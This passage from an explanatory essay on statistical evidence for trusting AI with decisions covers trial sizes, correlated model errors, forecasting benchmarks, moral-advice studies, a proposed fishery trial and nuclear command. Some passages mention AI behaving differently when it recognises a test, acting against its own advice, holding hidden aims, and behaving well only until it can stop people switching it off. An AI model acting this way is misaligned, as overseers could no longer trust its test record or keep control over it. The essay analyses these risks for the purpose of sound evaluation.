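*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for assessing AI systems, gives the exact numbers for the first three rows below.

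| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 1 in 10 |
| 299 | 1 in 100 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| About 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Running 30,000 trials at ten a day would take about eight years. If one trial failed, the limit would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and the testers would need about 47,000 trials to make the same claim.

A short test can easily miss a real fault. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), researchers gave models a software tool that failed at random, at set rates. When the rate was 1 in 1,000 or less, the tool did not fail in any of 90 runs of 50 trials each.

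The 3/*n* formula, which doctors call the rule of three, has long been used to plan and judge drug trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "no serious adverse effects" means little unless the researchers looked hard for them and followed enough patients for long enough. The same applies to fishing quotas, since a bad one may do no visible harm for ten years. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients who took a painkiller. If none had developed liver problems, the upper limit on the rate would have been 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected a few cases in any group that size, even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. A test of AI fishery management would also need a comparison, because fish stocks occasionally crash under good managers.

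Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean test result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1 in 100 prompts or 1 in 200. If it gives none in 520 test prompts, the odds that it has the lower rate improve about 14-fold. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result improves the odds only 1.3-fold. So ordinary tests, though quite informative about common faults, are nearly useless for rare ones.

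A test that separates dangerous models from safe ones more reliably can provide more evidence than a longer test. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, imagines a test that provokes harmful behaviour in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If a model showed no harmful behaviour on this test, the odds that it is safe would rise ninefold, as much as they would after about 4,400 ordinary prompts. It is hard to know whether a test is this good, because nobody has a collection of models already known to be dangerous in the relevant way.

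Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered flight software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. The expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, found that driverless cars would need to drive millions and perhaps billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability on injuries and deaths. Even if Waymo's 170.7 million miles had included no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, compared with about 1.2 on American roads. That distance could therefore give strong evidence about injuries and still leave the question of deaths open.

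People can trust a machine because of how it was built as well as because of its record. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, one engineer argues that nobody builds a car without precautions, and that how much confidence safe driving adds depends on how much people already had. An engineer who understands how a brake works can be fairly confident in it before testing. Nobody understands the inner workings of a large language model nearly as well, so more of our confidence in it has to come from testing.

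### When every copy makes the same mistake

The 3/*n* formula works only if the trials are independent. Suppose researchers write 100 crisis scenarios and run a model 300 times on each. That looks like 30,000 trials. But if the model misreads one scenario, it may misread it every time. A standard correction gives the number of independent trials that a test is worth:

*n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 1, the test gives as much information as 100 independent trials, and the upper limit is 3%. If *ρ* is 0.5, it gives as much as about 200, and the limit is 1.5%. Current models gave inconsistent answers in the nuclear benchmark, so repeated runs do add some information, but new scenarios add far more.

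Shared mistakes also make failures in use more likely to happen together. Suppose 200 fisheries each have their own human adviser, who has a 1% chance of making a disastrous mistake in any year. On average, two fisheries fail each year. Suppose instead that they all use copies of one AI model with the same 1% risk, caused by a flaw the copies share. In most years no fishery fails, but in about one year in 100 all of them do. The average number of failures is the same, but a country that can import enough fish to replace two failed fisheries may go hungry when all 200 fail.

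Using models from different companies gives limited protection against error, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose that answer.

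Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from about 2024, and cites figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1. The figure for models probably overstates their shared bias, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Under that definition, two forecasters who said 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. It's also unclear whether the human figures were calculated the same way. Still, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) draws the same practical lesson, that combining forecasts helps most when the models tend to err in different ways.

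Human institutions share errors too. In 2002, American and British intelligence agencies both wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, partly because they relied on some of the same informants. Officers in one headquarters have often attended the same staff college and read the same morning report, so their errors may be more alike than those of a typical crowd of forecasters. AI has one advantage here, because a developer who finds a flaw can correct every copy in a day, faster than anyone could retrain a general staff.

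Having a person check the AI's work reduces the risk only if the two fail in different cases. If each misses one dangerous plan in 100 and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. *R-BED* points out that without evidence of independence, the safe assumption is that both miss the same plans, which leaves the rate at one in 100. An officer who learned the job from the same AI system may well miss nearly all the same plans as the AI.

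### Forecasting skill is not the same as good aims

AI systems got much better at forecasting in 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional records in such tournaments. On 5 September, an AI won one of Metaculus' seasonal cups for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

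These results deserve some caution. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving machines with a fixed human score, though Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' work. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the questions for which ForecastBench gives forecasters the current prediction-market price. None of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested, human or machine, clearly beat that price, so a system could score well on those questions by copying it. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI company compares the tournament wins to exhibition matches but no longer doubts that the systems are close to human level.

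Decisions also require forecasts of what would happen under each option, which these contests seldom test. A president considering a blockade needs to know whether it would make war more likely than doing nothing, rather than whether there will be a war. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when researchers tried such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected AI to improve gradually on these questions, and thought it was still worse than top superforecasters.

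Even perfect forecasts would only be evidence of competence. Suppose a system correctly forecasts a 5% chance that an attack will provoke retaliation. Given that forecast, one leader may decide the risk is too high and hold back, while another may accept it and attack. The forecast's accuracy therefore doesn't show what the system would do if it had to choose.

Evidence that an AI has good aims has to come from situations in which it could perform better by acting wrongly. Researchers could give it a goal that is easier to reach by harming something the goal leaves out, and see what it does when it has no reason to suspect a test. They could also look for signs of a hidden aim in its inner workings, which is one of the conditions that Bentham's Bulldog sets for handoff. Neither method is reliable yet.

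### Do people prefer a machine's moral advice?

Several studies have asked people to rate AI's moral reasoning. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults pairs of moral judgments, one from a person and one from GPT-4, without naming the sources. The participants rated GPT-4's judgments as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. After learning that one of each pair came from a computer, they identified the computer's judgment more often than chance, perhaps because it was better written.

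In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger human benchmark, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in *The New York Times*. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on the same dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

These ratings measure how good the advice seemed to readers. That has some value, because people are more likely to follow advice they respect, and it would be hard to justify giving power to a system that most people found repellent. But raters can't check moral advice against a known answer, and they usually have nothing to lose if the advice is wrong. Developers also train models to give answers that people rate highly, so a high rating may partly show that the training worked. A newspaper column also has to entertain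 as well as advise.

People's approval of a model's advice is even weaker evidence of how the model would act. A model can give wise advice about sharing a fishery and then deplete it when making the decisions itself. A more useful study would have the same model first give advice and then make the decisions, and count how often it followed its own advice.

### What carries over to more capable AI?

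The arithmetic applies to any system, however intelligent. Without other evidence, thirty trials with no failures leave an upper limit of about one in ten on the failure rate, whether the system is a chatbot or a superintelligence.

Scores go out of date quickly. Results in the fishing experiments improved a good deal between the 2024 and 2026 models, and forecasting improved within months, so a poor result today is weak evidence that a later model will fail. A good result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a later model could have different faults. Ordinary software has the same problem, since every repair produces a slightly different program. To get around this, Butler and Finelli assumed that a program improves steadily as engineers remove its faults. Even under that assumption, and for a slow system that could be tested 1,000 times faster than real time, removing the last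 fault that mattered would take between 19 and 66 years.

A more capable model would probably be better at recognising when it is being tested, so a clean test record might be weaker evidence of good judgement. Kim and colleagues found that better models share more errors. If that trend continues, using one model to check another will also help less.

Results about whether AI can be trusted with power are the hardest to extend from weaker systems to advanced ones. Bentham's Bulldog asks for a record of good low-stakes decisions, which would be encouraging. But a system that people can switch off has a reason to behave well whatever its aims are, and it loses that reason once it can stop them from switching it off. Experiments on weaker systems don't test what happens then, because people can still switch those systems off.

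### A trial for fishery quotas

A fair trial of AI judgement is possible for fisheries, because there are many of them and people can usually repair a mistake. Canada has thousands of lakes with walleye, the fish in the earlier harvest simulations. A trial could use 225 of them, far enough apart that anglers wouldn't simply move from one to another:

1. The government writes down the goal: the largest average catch over 20 years, with every stock above a floor of 80% of its most productive level.
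2. For the first three years, biologists set every quota. The AI system makes its own recommendations, which officials record but don't use. If it predicts the surveys worse than the biologists do, the trial stops.
3. Officials then divide the lakes by lot into three groups of 75. In the first, the AI sets each year's quota and may not raise it by more than a quarter at a time. In the second, biologists decide after seeing advice from the same AI. In the third, officials apply a simple, well-tuned rule.
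4. All three groups get the same survey data. The survey crews don't know which group a lake belongs to.
5. If a stock falls below the floor, officials close the lake and restock it, and it counts as a failure.

The main comparison is between the AI and the biologists with AI advice, because the government would rely on those biologists if it kept the decision. The main outcome is the share of lakes that fall below the floor, and the second is the average catch. If 20% of the biologists' lakes and 5% of the AI's fell below the floor, groups of 75 lakes each would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

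The trial needs to be long. In the 1,000-tonne fishery described at the start, the floor would be 400 tonnes. A fleet that took 120 tonnes a year from the untouched stock would pass a 15-year trial, with about 437 tonnes of fish left, but fail a 20-year trial, with about 310 tonnes left.

The government should publish in advance what would count against the AI:

- more of its lakes fall below the floor than the biologists' lakes;
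- its average catch is at least 5% lower, with no fewer failures;
- pike, perch or fish-eating birds decline more in its lakes, although the written goal doesn't mention them.

A tie would also count against handing over the decision, because the biologists would have done as well and could still overrule bad advice. If the simple rule did as well as either, the ministry could avoid the expense. Only the third test has much bearing on aims, and even there a decline might come from ignorance.

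Chupilkin's problem would be smaller here than in a laboratory because the quotas would be real, but two other problems would remain. Developers would replace their models many times in 20 years, so the result would apply to a way of choosing and replacing models rather than to any one model. And even if none of the AI's 75 lakes failed, the upper limit on the chance of failure would be about 4% per lake, and higher if one flaw could affect them all.

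### Why nobody can run this trial for nuclear weapons

Nuclear decisions lack nearly all the conditions that make the fishery trial work. Researchers can't put a president in charge of some worlds and an AI in charge of others, then compare the results. No nuclear decision is small enough for testing an AI with limited authority, and the deaths from a mistake can't be undone.

Recording an AI's advice during real crises would be safe, but there are too few crises. If one as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis came every eight years, 30,000 such crises would take 240,000 years. Analysts also couldn't score most of the advice. If a president ignored a system's advice to make a nuclear threat and the crisis ended peacefully, no one would know whether the threat would have ended it sooner or started a war.

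Simulated crises are easy to repeat, but Kaur notes that a test predicts behaviour only if its cases resemble those the model will face in use. Nobody knows what the next nuclear crisis will look like, and a model may decide differently if the crisis appears to be simulated.

Parts of the job can be tested properly. Engineers could give a system thousands of recorded satellite warnings, including those from 1983, when sunlit clouds misled Soviet computers, and count its false alarms. A good result would support using the system to check warnings, but not to decide how to respond.

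No trial has shown that presidents' judgement is good enough either. They have gone 81 years without using nuclear weapons, which is a short record, but an AI given the same authority would start with no record.
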